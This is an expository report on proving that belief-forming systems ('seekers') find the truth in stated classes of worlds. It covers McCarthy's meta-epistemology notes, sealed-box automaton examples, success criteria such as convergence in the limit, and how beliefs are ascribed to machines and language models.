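# Specifying a Belief-Forming System and Proving That It Finds the Truth in Stated Classes of Worlds

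## The idea of studying a knowledge seeker and its world from outside

A scientist, a statistical procedure and a computer program that learns from data all take in observations and arrive at beliefs. Whether such a process leads to the truth is an old question in epistemology, the theory of knowledge. Since the middle of the twentieth century, mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have worked on a narrower version that can be answered exactly. They describe a world mathematically, describe a belief-forming system that observes it, and try to prove that the system will reach true beliefs, or good approximations to them, in every world of a stated kind. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", called such a system a knowledge-seeker, which this report shortens to "seeker". The set of worlds a proof covers is called its world class.

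A designer who invents both a world and a seeker knows the facts of that world because he specified them. Whether the seeker ends up believing those facts is therefore a definite question, and the answer can sometimes be proved. Nobody can check a method of inquiry against the actual world in this way, because the facts would have to come from some other source, and every source of facts is itself a method of inquiry. An astronomer who doubts her telescope can compare it with a second telescope, but she can't check either one against the facts directly.

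### McCarthy's notes, 1977 to 1988

McCarthy came to the subject from a practical need. McCarthy and Hayes (1969) pointed out that nobody can design a program to act intelligently without taking some position on what knowledge is and how one gets it. They split the problem of artificial intelligence into an epistemological part and a heuristic part. McCarthy (1977) returned to this division in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*. Roughly, the epistemological part concerns the language and framework in which a program can state facts and hypotheses, and the heuristic part concerns search and experiment.

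*Models of Epistemological Systems* (McCarthy, 1977), the earliest of McCarthy's notes on seekers and worlds, describes imaginary robots that live in a cellular automaton, a grid of simple units that all change state by one fixed rule. McCarthy asks how someone might program a robot to study its universe, and what it could discover. He also asks how an observer outside the system can describe what the robot believes and intends. He held that these questions have mathematical answers, which depend neither on science nor on philosophical commitments. He acknowledged that choosing an automaton as the model already excludes many possible universes.

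McCarthy modeled this approach on metamathematics. Metamathematicians treat a whole mathematical theory, including its axioms and rules of proof, as an object and prove things about it by ordinary mathematics, without arguing over the truth of each axiom. In *A Programme for Meta-Epistemology* (1979), McCarthy names the results he had in mind. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent theory with checkable axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statement neither provable nor refutable. Gerhard Gentzen proved arithmetic consistent, using methods that go somewhat beyond arithmetic. Logicians also proved that a contradiction in classical arithmetic would produce one in intuitionist arithmetic, which drops the rule that every statement or its negation holds, and vice versa. These theorems changed how philosophers of mathematics argue but did not end the philosophy of mathematics, and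 McCarthy expected only a similar effect on epistemology.

The comparison makes the new subject look stronger than it is in one respect. Arithmetic is already formal, so a theorem about it applies to exactly what mathematicians use. The actual world has no given axioms, and McCarthy conceded in *Metaphilosophy* (1980) that philosophical dispute would return as soon as anyone claimed that a theorem applied to the actual world.

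Studying a seeker and its world from outside changes some arguments even before any theorems are proved. It plainly makes sense to speak of facts that a seeker in a mathematical world could never know, because the designer can connect the seeker so weakly to part of that world that no information about that part arrives. Philosophers have doubted whether it makes sense to speak of facts that nobody could ever know. In *Ding an sich* (1988), a message to a mailing list on artificial intelligence, McCarthy extended the point to our own world. He argued that it did not come into being for the convenience of scientists, and that no theorem guarantees that intelligent beings who evolve in a world can discover all its laws.

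McCarthy (2006), in *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy*, later described this as the third-person point of view, which asks how *it* knows, whereas philosophers had usually asked how *I* know. A traditional sceptic will object that the first-person question was the hard one, and that stipulating a world assumes the difficulty away. McCarthy did not try to refute the sceptic. In *A proposal for meta-epistemology* (1982), he adopted the everyday realism on which there is a physical world with seekers as parts of it, and granted that philosophers find this naive. Assuming realism does not refute scepticism, but it seems harmless as a choice of what to study, because the world's existence is only stipulated within the mathematics and nobody has to believe it.

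McCarthy also wanted to separate what a seeker can accept from how it searches. His 1979 programme does this with a Socratic tutor, who proposes observations, experiments, conjectures and inferences. The seeker takes nothing on the tutor's authority and uses its built-in knowledge and rules to accept or reject each step. McCarthy calls the seeker's epistemology adequate for a fact if the tutor can lead the seeker to discover it. He also requires that no tutor be able to lead the seeker into a contradiction, though he expected to relax this condition later.

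The two conditions are too weak on their own, and a useful theorem must also cover what the seeker will reject. For example, suppose a seeker accepts any proposal consistent with what it has already accepted. No tutor can lead it into a contradiction, and a truthful tutor can lead it to any fact it can state in its language, but a deceptive tutor can get it to accept many falsehoods that are consistent with each other.

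In *Meta-epistemology in philosophy and artificial intelligence* (1985), McCarthy defines meta-epistemology as the study of how the structure of a world that contains a seeker affects what the seeker can know about it. (Philosophers also use the word for the study of what claims about knowledge mean and what makes them true.) In his account, what a seeker can know depends on what it can observe, what it can do, the language of its beliefs, what it knows beforehand, and the principles by which it forms new beliefs from old beliefs and experience. A theorem would specify all of these, along with the structure of the world, and conclude that the seeker can accept a certain fact A and will not come to accept B. B might be a falsehood that the seeker's rules exclude, or a truth that it cannot reach.

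McCarthy's own suggestion for a theorem concerned truths that a knowledge seeker cannot reach. In Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid*, a doctor explains that sleeping potions work because they contain a "dormitive virtue", a phrase now used for explanations that explain nothing. McCarthy partly defends the doctor. Suppose that a potion's strength depends on the amount of some substance in it, that the substance passes into the vapour at a certain temperature and condenses again without loss, and that it decomposes before anyone can isolate it. Then dormitive virtue is a respectable concept, and somebody may have had to consider it before anyone thought of heating the potion. Atoms were in a similar position for almost a century. They explained many phenomena while many scientists declined to call them real, and Wilhelm Ostwald, the leading doubter, accepted them only in the early twentieth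 century.

The conjecture is that in certain worlds a seeker must be able to posit entities it cannot define from its past experience, or it will never think of the experiments that would reveal some parts of the world. A proof would count against operationalism, the doctrine that a concept means only the procedures for measuring it. McCarthy had already sketched the kinds of seeker such a theorem would compare in the 1979 programme. One can form hypotheses only about relations between its sensations and its movements, as a strict empiricist would want. Another, after Kant, must fit its hypotheses to certain built-in ideas. A third can introduce undefined terms and propose laws that connect them, even if no experiment could decide those laws.

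McCarthy never got further than the sketch. In 1979 he wrote that he could not yet state epistemological questions precisely enough to treat them mathematically. In 1985 he explained that he had put off publishing until he had a theorem about which strategies discover what knowledge in what kind of world. He still had none, and he hoped others would solve the problems he had been unable to solve. McCarthy (1988), a later version of the same draft, keeps that passage unchanged.

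Work of roughly this form already existed. Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that no computable rule for assigning degrees of confirmation detects every computable pattern. Ray Solomonoff published a scheme in 1964 for predicting computable patterns in general, and E. Mark Gold proved theorems in 1967 on which classes of languages a learner can identify from examples. McCarthy cited none of the three in the draft. He did discuss one forerunner, Edward Moore's 1956 paper on working out the structure of an automaton by experiment, but he preferred the example of a physicist built inside the Game of Life, a simulated grid world.

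The omission looks odd, since Putnam, Solomonoff and Gold all fix a class of possible data and ask what a seeker with given rules can come to accept or predict. Part of the explanation may be that McCarthy wanted theorems about a seeker inside its world. In the work of the other three, the seeker receives data from a world that it does not inhabit and cannot influence, and its hypotheses concern patterns in those data. McCarthy also expected, as he wrote in *Approaching Epistemology from Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1980), that an effective seeker in a world like ours would work with whole theories about things it only partly observes, and would confirm or revise them in complicated ways. In 2006 he still held that the line of theory that includes Solomonoff's work has little application to common-sense information. His objection to the subject matter is fair, but the theorems do have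 the form he had asked for.

### Hypotheses, observations, methods and probabilities

A problem from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) can introduce the small vocabulary that the theorems share. An ornithologist examines ravens one after another and wants to know whether all ravens are black.

An observation sequence is the ordered list of what the seeker observes, such as black, black, white, and so on without end. For this problem, a world can be one such infinite sequence, and the world class can be all of them. A hypothesis is a claim that is true in some worlds of the class and false in others. "All ravens are black" is true in exactly one world, the sequence in which every observation is black.

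A method is a rule that takes the observations so far and returns a conjecture. It is computable if a computer program could carry it out. "Conjecture that all ravens are black until a raven of another colour turns up" is computable, since a program only has to check the colours observed so far. "Conjecture the shortest program that reproduces the colours so far" is a definite rule, but no program can follow it in every case, because no general procedure can tell which programs ever produce an output.

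A probability measure assigns a probability to every finite sequence of observations, and the probability of each sequence equals the sum of the probabilities of its possible extensions by one more observation. For example, if a separate fair coin toss determined whether each raven was black or white, each of the eight possible colour sequences for three ravens would have probability 1/8.

A prior is the probability that a seeker gives a hypothesis before it sees any data, and a posterior is the probability it gives afterwards. Suppose the ornithologist considers only two hypotheses, that every raven is black and that a fair coin decides each colour, with priors of 0.1 and 0.9. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply each prior by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, and then to rescale the results so that they sum to one. After n black ravens in a row, the posterior of "every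 raven is black" is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/2ⁿ),

which is about 0.78 after five ravens and 0.99 after ten. A single white raven would send it to zero for good.

### Reliable beliefs and consistent beliefs

Now suppose the ornithologist gives "every raven is black" a prior probability of zero and is certain of the coin hypothesis. She can still be consistent, obeying every law of probability and applying Bayes' rule correctly. But if the world contains only black ravens, she will never find the truth. After seeing a million of them, she will still give "every raven is black" a probability of zero and the next raven a one-half probability of being white.

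The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example without probabilities. A sceptical seeker accepts only what the observations entail, so it reports that not all ravens are black once it has seen an exception and otherwise gives no answer. A bold seeker conjectures that all ravens are black if the first one it sees is black, and drops the conjecture if an exception appears. In every world of the class, the bold seeker eventually reaches the right answer and keeps it, and learning theorists call such a method reliable. The encyclopedia grants that the next raven could be white however many black ones have gone before, and that the sceptic breaks no canon of rationality. Its only criticism is that the sceptic never gets the answer in the world where every raven is black. The bold seeker does, but it is never certain that its current answer is the final one.

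Reliability doesn't require a seeker to be consistent with its evidence at every moment either. A seeker could insist for the first hundred birds that all ravens are black, whatever it sees, and then switch to the bold method. In some worlds it would contradict its own evidence for a while, but it would still settle on the right answer in every world. Few people would recommend this method, which suggests that we want more than reliability alone, such as speed or sensible beliefs along the way.

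We can prove a seeker consistent by examining only its beliefs and rules, but to prove it reliable we must show that it succeeds in every world of the class. The same seeker can therefore be reliable in one class and unreliable in another. For example, the ornithologist who believes only in the coin is reliable in a class that contains only coin worlds. Logic has a similar gap between consistency and truth. Gödel's work implies that if ordinary arithmetic is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent", even though that axiom is false.

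A proof of reliability supports a claim about every world in a class, and relying on such a proof raises three questions. How completely must the designer describe the world, the seeker and the link between them before the claim has a definite meaning? What does a proof about mathematical worlds show about the actual world, which may lie outside the class? Without a proof, how much can one learn by running the seeker in an artificial world whose facts the builder knows?

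## Specifying the world, the seeker and its beliefs

Before anyone can prove that a seeker finds the truth, the designer has to say what the world is like, what other worlds it might have been, what the seeker can observe and do, and how it turns observations into beliefs. This full description is the specification. If part of it is missing, a claim about the seeker often has no definite truth value, because whether the claim is true depends on how the gap is filled.

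### The world and its alternatives

A small example can illustrate most of the ideas. A sealed box has two keys, a and b, and a lamp. The machine inside has at most three states. Each state determines whether the lamp is on and which state comes next when the seeker presses a or b. The machine always starts in state 1. The seeker presses keys, watches the lamp, and tries to work out which machine is in the box.

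A state diagram lists these facts about a machine. With three states and two keys it has six entries for the next state, each with three possible values, and three entries for the lamp, each with two. That makes

3⁶ × 2³ = 729 × 8 = 5,832

diagrams. Machines with one or two states are among them, as diagrams with states that the machine never enters.

The number of distinct behaviours is smaller, because some diagrams differ only in ways the seeker could never see, such as having the labels of states 2 and 3 swapped. Two behaviours need only one state (lamp always on and lamp always off), 24 need two states and 1,028 need three, for a total of 1,054. Domaratzki, Kisman and Shallit study how this kind of count grows with the number of states in *On the Number of Distinct Languages Accepted by Finite Automata*. Their automata accept or reject strings, which is equivalent to turning a lamp on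 or off.

The laws of the world must specify what happens in every state the world can reach. The Game of Life, for example, is a grid of cells, each in state 0 or 1 and each with eight neighbours. *A Programme for Meta-Epistemology* gives the rule correctly: a cell goes to 0 if fewer than two or more than three neighbours are in state 1, keeps its state if exactly two are, and goes to 1 if exactly three are. McCarthy's 1988 message accidentally has "more than 4" instead of "more than three", so a cell with exactly four neighbours in state 1 has no next state, and nobody can prove what happens in a grid once such a cell appears.

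The designer also has to state the class of possible worlds. If the only possible world is the box with diagram number 417, a seeker that ignores the lamp and always announces "417" is always right. Requiring success in all 5,832 boxes rules out this seeker.

In *Metaphilosophy*, McCarthy calls state diagrams neither plausible nor tractable as models of a world. He prefers systems of interacting automata, which provide models of causality and ability. These systems are also much easier to write down, because a state diagram for twenty interacting parts with two states each would need more than a million states. He is surely right about anything that resembles the actual world, but even the tiny box is enough to show some of the ways a proof can fail.

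### What the seeker can observe and do

Suppose that two worlds in the class would give the seeker the same observations whatever it did. The seeker then goes through the same internal states and holds the same beliefs in both. (If it uses random numbers, it has the same chances of ending up with each belief.) So if a sentence is true in one world and false in the other, the seeker can't believe it in the first and reject it in the second. Many negative results about seekers rest on this fact, and nobody can apply it until the designer has specified what the seeker observes and does.

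Moore (1956), in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, worked out much of this for boxes with keys and lamps. One of his results is for an experimenter who has the diagram but doesn't know which state the machine is in. If any experiment can tell two states of an n-state machine apart, one with n − 1 lamp readings can.

The proof sorts states into groups, starting with states that show the same lamp reading in the same group. If any two states are distinguishable at all, there are at least two groups at the start. Each round then splits any group in which pressing the same key takes two members into different groups. Every round adds at least one group until a round splits nothing, and after that no experiment can separate the states that remain together. Since n states can form at most n groups, n − 2 rounds are enough. Each round corresponds to one key press, so in a three-state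 box one press is enough, with a reading before and after it.

We can compare two boxes by the same argument if we treat their diagrams as one diagram with six states. If two of the 5,832 machines behave differently, some sequence of at most four presses from the start reveals the difference. A seeker with a supply of identical fresh boxes could therefore learn their behaviour exactly by trying every sequence of up to four keys.

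With a single box, the seeker may do much worse. Suppose key a leads from state 1 to state 2, key b leads from state 1 to state 3, and the machine never leaves either state once it gets there. The seeker can find out whether a lights the lamp or whether b does, but not both. If it presses a first, it will always see the same thing in two boxes that differ only in the lamp setting of state 3.

Moore's example of this is a known machine whose starting state is unknown. Three of its four states show the same lamp reading. One key sends the first and third of these to the same state, and the other key sends the first and second to the same state, so pressing either key first destroys information that the other would have preserved.

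So no seeker can learn the full behaviour of every box in the class from one copy. The designer can add a reset key, ask for less than the full behaviour, or shrink the class. According to McCarthy's summary of Moore in *Metaphilosophy*, the most tractable machines are those in which every state can still be reached, whatever the experimenter has done so far.

The box may also contain a hidden counter. If the seeker presses a a hundred times and the lamp stays off, the lamp may still turn on at press 101. A bound on the number of states lets the seeker rule this out. In a three-state box, repeated presses of a reach every state they will ever reach within the first three readings, so if the lamp is off in all three, pressing a again will never turn it on. With at most 1,000 states the seeker needs 1,000 readings, and without a bound it can never be certain that the lamp will stay off.

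McCarthy was more hopeful about inquiry in practice. In *Approaching Epistemology from Artificial Intelligence* he compares science to solving a substitution cipher, where each letter stands for another. The solver has no proof that the solution is unique, yet almost always finds the intended message, and McCarthy knew of no substantial cryptogram with two solutions. However, the solver already knows what kind of cipher it is, which limits the possibilities to the 26! ways of rearranging the alphabet, just as a bound on states limits the possible machines. If the cipher could change its rule after the thousandth letter, a solution that fitted the first thousand would prove little about the rest.

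### A physicist in the Game of Life

The seeker in the box example is outside its world, whereas McCarthy's physicist is a pattern of cells in Life. Small patterns called gliders move across the grid, and glider guns emit streams of them that can act as signals in a working computer. McCarthy asked what such a computer would need in order to discover that the Life rule is the fundamental physics of its world.

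The seeker needs some contact with its surroundings. McCarthy (1983), in *Gedanken Experiments with Life World Physicists*, notes that a program can never discover anything about the world outside its computer if it has no built-in facts about that world and does not interact with it. In the Life world, acting on the surroundings is fairly easy, since a controllable glider gun will do, but sensing them is harder. McCarthy compares this to a world in which machine guns are the only means of sending information, and he expected that contact with random cells would probably destroy the physicist.

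McCarthy considers protecting the physicist with a shield, an active pattern that constantly reports its own condition and might even advance into random cells. If no shield can hold its position, the physicist might retreat through open space, building new shield faster than the random cells destroy the old one. If that fails too, physicists could survive only in Life worlds with enough regularity, much as humans can't survive in the centre of a star. McCarthy doesn't object to this restriction in itself, but he sees that if the conditions for survival are too strict, physicists may be unable to discover the physics of their world. For example, a physicist that can live only among sparse, orderly patterns might never see a cell with all eight neighbours in state 1, and so could not tell Life from a rule that differs only in that case.

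A simulation would hide the physics completely. Suppose a Life computer simulates a second cellular automaton, which contains a computer whose sensors report only on simulated cells. The simulated computer would observe the same things if the second automaton were the fundamental physics. By the argument about identical observations, it must hold the same beliefs about fundamental physics in both worlds, so it can't be right in both. It could still discover the second automaton's rule exactly, and whether that counts as success depends on what the designer asks of it. McCarthy wrote in a 1988 message that Life could also simulate, extremely slowly, any theory of our own world.

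Good sensors may not be enough to find the truth. McCarthy imagined philosophers of science in a Life world who hold that the hypothesis "our physics is the Life automaton" is meaningless and try to forbid it. A physicist who obeyed them would never accept the true hypothesis, no matter what it observed.

### Hypotheses, search and computing limits

The hypothesis language determines which truths the seeker can state. If the specification omits it, we can't prove that the seeker will ever express the right answer, let alone believe it.

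McCarthy's conjecture against operationalism concerns this part of the specification. In *Metaphilosophy* he describes an idea like dormitive virtue as theory adopted before anyone knows how to connect it to observation. He imagines several possible worlds in which that connection differs. A seeker free to use undefined terms can propose the hypothesis immediately in any of these worlds, while an operationalist first needs a procedure that defines the term.

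We can prove a weak version of the conjecture with the sealed box. Let key a move the machine from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1, let key b do nothing, and let the lamp be on only in state 3. Suppose the seeker's language allows only laws that give the next lamp reading from the current key press and the last k presses and readings. No such law is true of this box, however large k is. If the last k presses were all b and the lamp stayed off, the machine could be in state 1 or state 2, and pressing a lights the lamp only if it is in state 2. A seeker that can refer to a hidden state can write the law in one line.

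An operationalist can reasonably reply by allowing laws about the whole history. For example, "The lamp is on when the number of a's so far leaves remainder two on division by three" mentions nothing hidden. In any finite box, we can define each reachable state by the key sequences that lead to it, so a language with such laws can express everything the seeker could test. McCarthy's theorem would therefore have to concern either richer worlds or which experiments a seeker would think of trying.

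McCarthy used the Socratic tutor, who proposes each step for the seeker to accept or reject, to set the problem of search aside. He thought that studying search and acceptance together would be very difficult. Search can take far longer than acceptance, as it does with a combination lock. Suppose the lamp lights only after one particular sequence of twenty presses. A tutor who knows the sequence can show it to the seeker in twenty presses, while a seeker with the same rules of acceptance but no tutor may need more than a million.

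The tutor can also choose a different experiment for each fact, so McCarthy's condition of adequacy is weaker than it looks. In the box where either first press is final, a tutor can lead the seeker to learn what a does or what b does. The seeker's epistemology is therefore adequate for each fact, although no seeker can learn both. A finding of inadequacy is more informative, because if even a tutor who knows the world can't lead the seeker to a fact, no search strategy will help under the same rules of acceptance.

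A probabilistic seeker also needs a prior, and "treat all possibilities equally" doesn't specify one. The lamp stays off forever in 1,188 of the 5,832 diagrams, so a uniform prior over diagrams gives that behaviour a probability of about 20%. A uniform prior over the 1,054 behaviours gives it less than 0.1%. Unless we know the prior, we can't prove how many readings the seeker needs to be 90% sure of anything.

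A seeker needs a suitable update rule as well as a good prior, because a seeker that never revises its beliefs will learn nothing. A machine in the class gives each reading a probability of either zero or one, so Bayes' rule deletes the diagrams that conflict with the readings and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Any two priors that give every diagram a nonzero probability will therefore leave the same diagrams after the same key presses.

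Computing limits matter because a program that can check 5,832 diagrams one by one may be impractical in a larger class. With twenty states there are more than 10⁵⁸ diagrams. McCarthy (1975), in an untitled memo, gives the extreme case of a computer built in Life. It can store the rule and a list of the cells outside its own memory strip that start in state 1. From these it can work out the state of its world at any definite time, but too slowly ever to predict its own future. Whether this computer can "work out what will happen" therefore depends on whether the specification requires the answer before the event.

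### When a state counts as a belief

A complete program listing doesn't specify what the seeker believes. McCarthy (1976) pointed out that anyone with the listing can predict what a program will do by simulating it with its environment, without using the concept of belief. *Approaching Epistemology from Artificial Intelligence* adds a relation B(state, sentence), which holds when the seeker believes that sentence in that state. Without B, we might prove that a memory cell will eventually contain 417 and keep it, but not that the seeker has found the truth about its box.

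The designer has to choose B carefully. If B may depend on which world is actual, we can define it so that the seeker believes exactly the true sentences, and even a brick would count as omniscient. A relation that depends only on the seeker's state can still credit the seeker with too much. A tape recorder that stores every key press and lamp reading holds all the evidence, so if B credits it with believing everything that follows from the evidence, it counts as a perfect reasoner even though it only stores data.

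The simplest choice is to define the seeker's beliefs as its explicit output, which is a printed diagram number or list of probabilities. This definition is precise and suits proofs, since the theorem only has to cover the printed answers. However, the seeker might print one diagram and choose its key presses as if another were true. We would then learn little from a theorem about the printed answers about the beliefs that guide its actions.

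McCarthy (1983), in *Ascriptionism*, says it is natural to hope for a definition that begins "P believes p if and only if". He had taken a less direct approach in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), which proposes definitions relative to an approximate theory and structural definitions that assess a whole scheme for assigning beliefs together. He also thought that seekers would need to ascribe beliefs themselves. In the 1975 memo, several Life computers that all know the physics and the initial configuration must still ascribe beliefs and purposes to one another to cooperate and compete effectively.

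In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) define exactly when a physical system's states can count as probabilistic beliefs. They start with a machine that changes state, perhaps randomly, in response to inputs. An interpretation assigns each machine state a probability distribution over the hidden states of an imagined world, and includes a model of how that world changes and produces inputs. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input arrives, the machine moves to a state whose assigned distribution is the one Bayes' rule requires.

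One of their examples is a machine that stores only a number d, the count of one kind of input minus the count of another, say heads minus tails. We can interpret it as working out which of two biases a coin has. Suppose that the coin lands heads either 3/4 or 1/4 of the time, with equal priors. The odds in favour of the 3/4 bias are then 3ᵈ to 1. Each head adds one to d and so triples the odds, and each tail subtracts one from d and so divides the odds by three. Under this interpretation, d = 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.9 for the 3/4 bias.

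But the same machine also fits a coin with biases 2/3 and 1/3, where the odds are 2ᵈ to 1, so d = 2 means a probability of 0.8 for the higher bias. Nothing in the machine's workings favours either reading. Virgo and colleagues accept that a machine can have several consistent interpretations that its dynamics alone don't settle, though they leave open whether a designer's intention or natural selection might. The designer of a seeker can stipulate the interpretation, so the ambiguity doesn't affect a proof about it, but it is a problem for anyone who finds a machine and wants to know what it believes.

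A consistent interpretation doesn't make the beliefs true either, since it depends only on the machine and not on what produces the inputs. If heads and tails alternate, d switches between 0 and 1, and the machine's belief moves between 0.5 and 0.75 forever while its model treats the tosses as independent. Consistency is also easy to obtain, because every machine has a consistent interpretation on which there is nothing to learn. A finite machine has a more interesting one only if some of its transitions are impossible.

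*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) addresses the problem of identifying beliefs in a machine that already exists. Large language models (LLMs) are programs trained to predict text. They output probabilities for the next word or part of a word, which aren't statements of belief. The usual way to measure a person's beliefs is to offer bets, but this fails for a model because it can't receive winnings. Researchers can see every number inside the model, though, and some train a probe, a separate small program that reads the model's internal activations to try to determine whether the model represents a sentence as true.

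Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for such a representation, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The representation should be accurate on questions where we would expect the model to have correct beliefs. It should be coherent, so that a sentence and its negation are not both represented as true and rephrasing a sentence makes no difference. It should be uniform, so that the same decoding method works for statements about cities and statements about numbers. Finally, the model should use the representation to produce its output. Researchers can test this last requirement by altering the representation. If they shift "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain, it was probably using the representation.

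Accuracy isn't enough by itself. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that scored well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, and accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would give. The probes had apparently picked up something that happened to coincide with truth in the original sentences.

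Researchers can test a representation for coherence without knowing which sentences are true. For example, they know that the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, even though they don't know which. But a representation of "most Westerners believe this" can be about as coherent as one of "this is true", so a coherent representation need not be a belief. There is also some weak evidence against uniformity, because Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern that separates true from false can differ between positive and negative sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that language models may have no representation that meets the four requirements. They think it would then be much less useful to say that the models have beliefs.

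The accuracy requirement can make a later proof that the seeker is reliable circular. Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking only that beliefs be reasonable given the training data, but chose accuracy because it is easier to test and does more to explain why a model performs well. If we choose B partly because it makes the seeker right about capital cities, we learn nothing new by proving that the seeker is right about them. A useful proof would therefore cover questions that we did not use to choose B.

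## Choosing what counts as finding the truth

After specifying which internal states count as which beliefs, the designer must define when those beliefs count as finding the truth. A seeker might become certain of the right answer after three observations, reach it eventually without ever detecting that it has, or only come close most of the time. The success criterion must be weak enough for some seeker to meet, but strong enough to exclude bad ones.

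### Six criteria

Certainty by a known time is the strongest criterion on the usual list. It requires a number n, stated in advance, such that in every world of the class the first n observations rule out every answer except the true one. At least one question about the three-state box meets this criterion, because three readings are enough to determine whether key a alone will ever light the lamp.

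Convergence in the limit requires only that in every world the seeker eventually reaches the true answer and keeps it, as the bold seeker does with the ravens. The seeker doesn't have to do so by a deadline or be certain that its answer is true.

A seeker that reports probabilities converges gradually if its probability for the true hypothesis gets as close to 1 as we like and stays there, even if it never reaches 1. The ornithologist who started at 0.1 for "every raven is black" was at 0.99 after ten black ravens and would never reach 1. When the possible answers form a list, gradual convergence is about as hard to achieve as convergence in the limit. We can turn a gradual seeker into one that gives definite answers by having it announce whichever hypothesis has a probability above one half. *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference* (Schulte, 2005) recounts that Putnam used this threshold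 when he tested Rudolf Carnap's rules for assigning degrees of confirmation.

Success with probability 1 allows a seeker to fail on some data, as long as the chance of getting such data is zero. Suppose the question is whether a coin is fair. A fair coin could land heads forever, and any sensible seeker would then call it unfair, but this has zero chance of happening. One rule that succeeds with probability 1 is to say "fair" after n tosses if the share of heads is within 1/n^(1/3) of one half, and "unfair" otherwise. If the coin is fair, the chance of a wrong verdict after 1,000 tosses is less than one in 100 million, and it keeps falling fast enough that, with probability 1, the rule makes only finitely many errors. If the coin is biased, the margin eventually becomes narrower than the bias, and with probability 1 the rule settles on "unfair".

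This probability is the chance in the world in the coin example, but some Bayesian theorems use the seeker's own prior, which can make success much too easy. The ornithologist who is certain of the coin hypothesis gives probability zero to the world where every raven is black, so by her own prior she succeeds with probability 1 even though she fails in that world.

Another criterion requires an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ after n observations. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant made it central to the theory of machine learning, where it is called "probably approximately correct". For example, 738 tosses are enough to estimate any coin's chance of heads to within 0.05 with 95% probability.

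Low regret requires the seeker to predict about as well as the best of some stated rivals, whether or not it finds the truth. If the seeker's total loss over n predictions is Lₙ and the best rival's is L*ₙ, the seeker's regret is Lₙ − L*ₙ. The usual requirement is that regret divided by n goes to zero whatever the data are. Suppose the rivals are "always predict black" and "always predict white", and the ravens alternate in colour. Each rival is wrong half the time, so a seeker that is also wrong half the time has no regret, even though it has missed an obvious pattern.

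| Criterion | What the seeker achieves | Waiting time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty by a known time | Data that rule out every false answer | Known, the same in every world | Will key a ever light the lamp? |
| Convergence in the limit | The true answer from some stage on | Depends on the world | Are all ravens black? |
| Gradual convergence | A probability for the truth that tends to 1 | Depends on the world | How probable is it that every raven is black? |
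| Success with probability 1 | Convergence, except on data with total chance zero | Usually depends on the world | Is the coin fair? |
| Error below ε with probability 1 − δ | An answer close to the truth, most of the time | Known, if one n covers the class | What is the coin's chance of heads? |
| Low regret | Losses not much above the best rival's | Often known for all data | What colour is the next raven? |

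The order from strong to weak is only rough, because the criteria differ in more than one respect. For example, a biologist who can make only 738 observations may well prefer a method that gives a good estimate after those observations to one that is guaranteed to find the exact truth, but at an unknown time.

*Unified Inductive Logic* (Lin 2024) describes the difference in waiting time as a swap in the order of two phrases. "For every world there is a sample size that is enough" lets the sample size depend on the world, while "there is a sample size that is enough for every world" is a stronger, uniform guarantee. Neither the bold seeker nor the coin rule has a uniform guarantee. The first white raven could be the fifth bird or the five-millionth. The coin rule's margin is wider than the bias until about the millionth toss if the chance of heads is 0.51, and until about the billionth if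 it is 0.501.

No rule can make the verdict on fairness uniform. For any number of tosses n, some bias is so small that the results have almost the same probabilities as with a fair coin. A seeker that nearly always outputs "fair" after n tosses of a fair coin will therefore nearly always output "fair" for the slightly biased coin too. Estimating the chance of heads is easier, because an estimate of 0.5 is only slightly wrong when the true chance is 0.501.

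### How the form of a hypothesis limits what a seeker can achieve

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a hypothesis verifiable if, whenever it is true, some finite set of observations eventually entails it, and refutable if, whenever it is false, some finite set of observations eventually contradicts it. In the class of all raven sequences, "some raven is white" is verifiable because one white raven proves it, but it is not refutable because no finite number of black ravens disproves it. "All ravens are black" is refutable but not verifiable.

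"Only finitely many ravens are white" is harder still, since every finite set of observations is consistent with both it and its negation. But a seeker can verify it in the limit, which *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems* (Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, 2016) defines as coming to permanently believe a claim in exactly those worlds where the claim is true. The seeker can do this by saying yes when the latest raven is black and no when it is white. It will eventually say yes for good if finitely many ravens are white, and will keep returning to no if infinitely many are.

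However, no seeker can decide this question in the limit, which would mean settling on the right answer whether that answer is yes or no. Suppose an adversary shows black ravens until the seeker says yes, then white ravens until it says no, then black ravens again, and so on. If the seeker stops switching answers, the adversary shows the same colour forever and the seeker's last answer is wrong. If the seeker keeps switching, it never settles on an answer.

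The philosopher Kevin Kelly generalized these examples in *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996). He classified hypotheses by how many times their definitions must alternate between "there is" and "for every". A hypothesis that needs only "there is", such as "There is a white raven", is verifiable, and one that needs only "for every", such as "Every raven is black", is refutable. "There is a raven after which every raven is black" has one alternation, so a seeker can verify it in the limit. A seeker can decide a hypothesis in the limit if we can write both it and its negation in this form.

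When a hypothesis has another alternation of quantifiers, gradual verification may be the best a seeker can achieve. "In the long run half of all ravens are white" means that for every margin there is a stage after which the share of white ravens observed so far stays within that margin of one half. No seeker can verify this hypothesis in the limit, but a seeker can report the number 1 − |share − 1/2|, which tends to 1 exactly when the hypothesis is true.

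Kelly also proved that a seeker can, in the limit, find the right hypothesis in a list if and only if each hypothesis can be split into finitely or countably many refutable ones. "Only finitely many ravens are white" can be split this way, into "none is white", "at most one is white", "at most two are white" and so on, but its negation, "infinitely many ravens are white", cannot.

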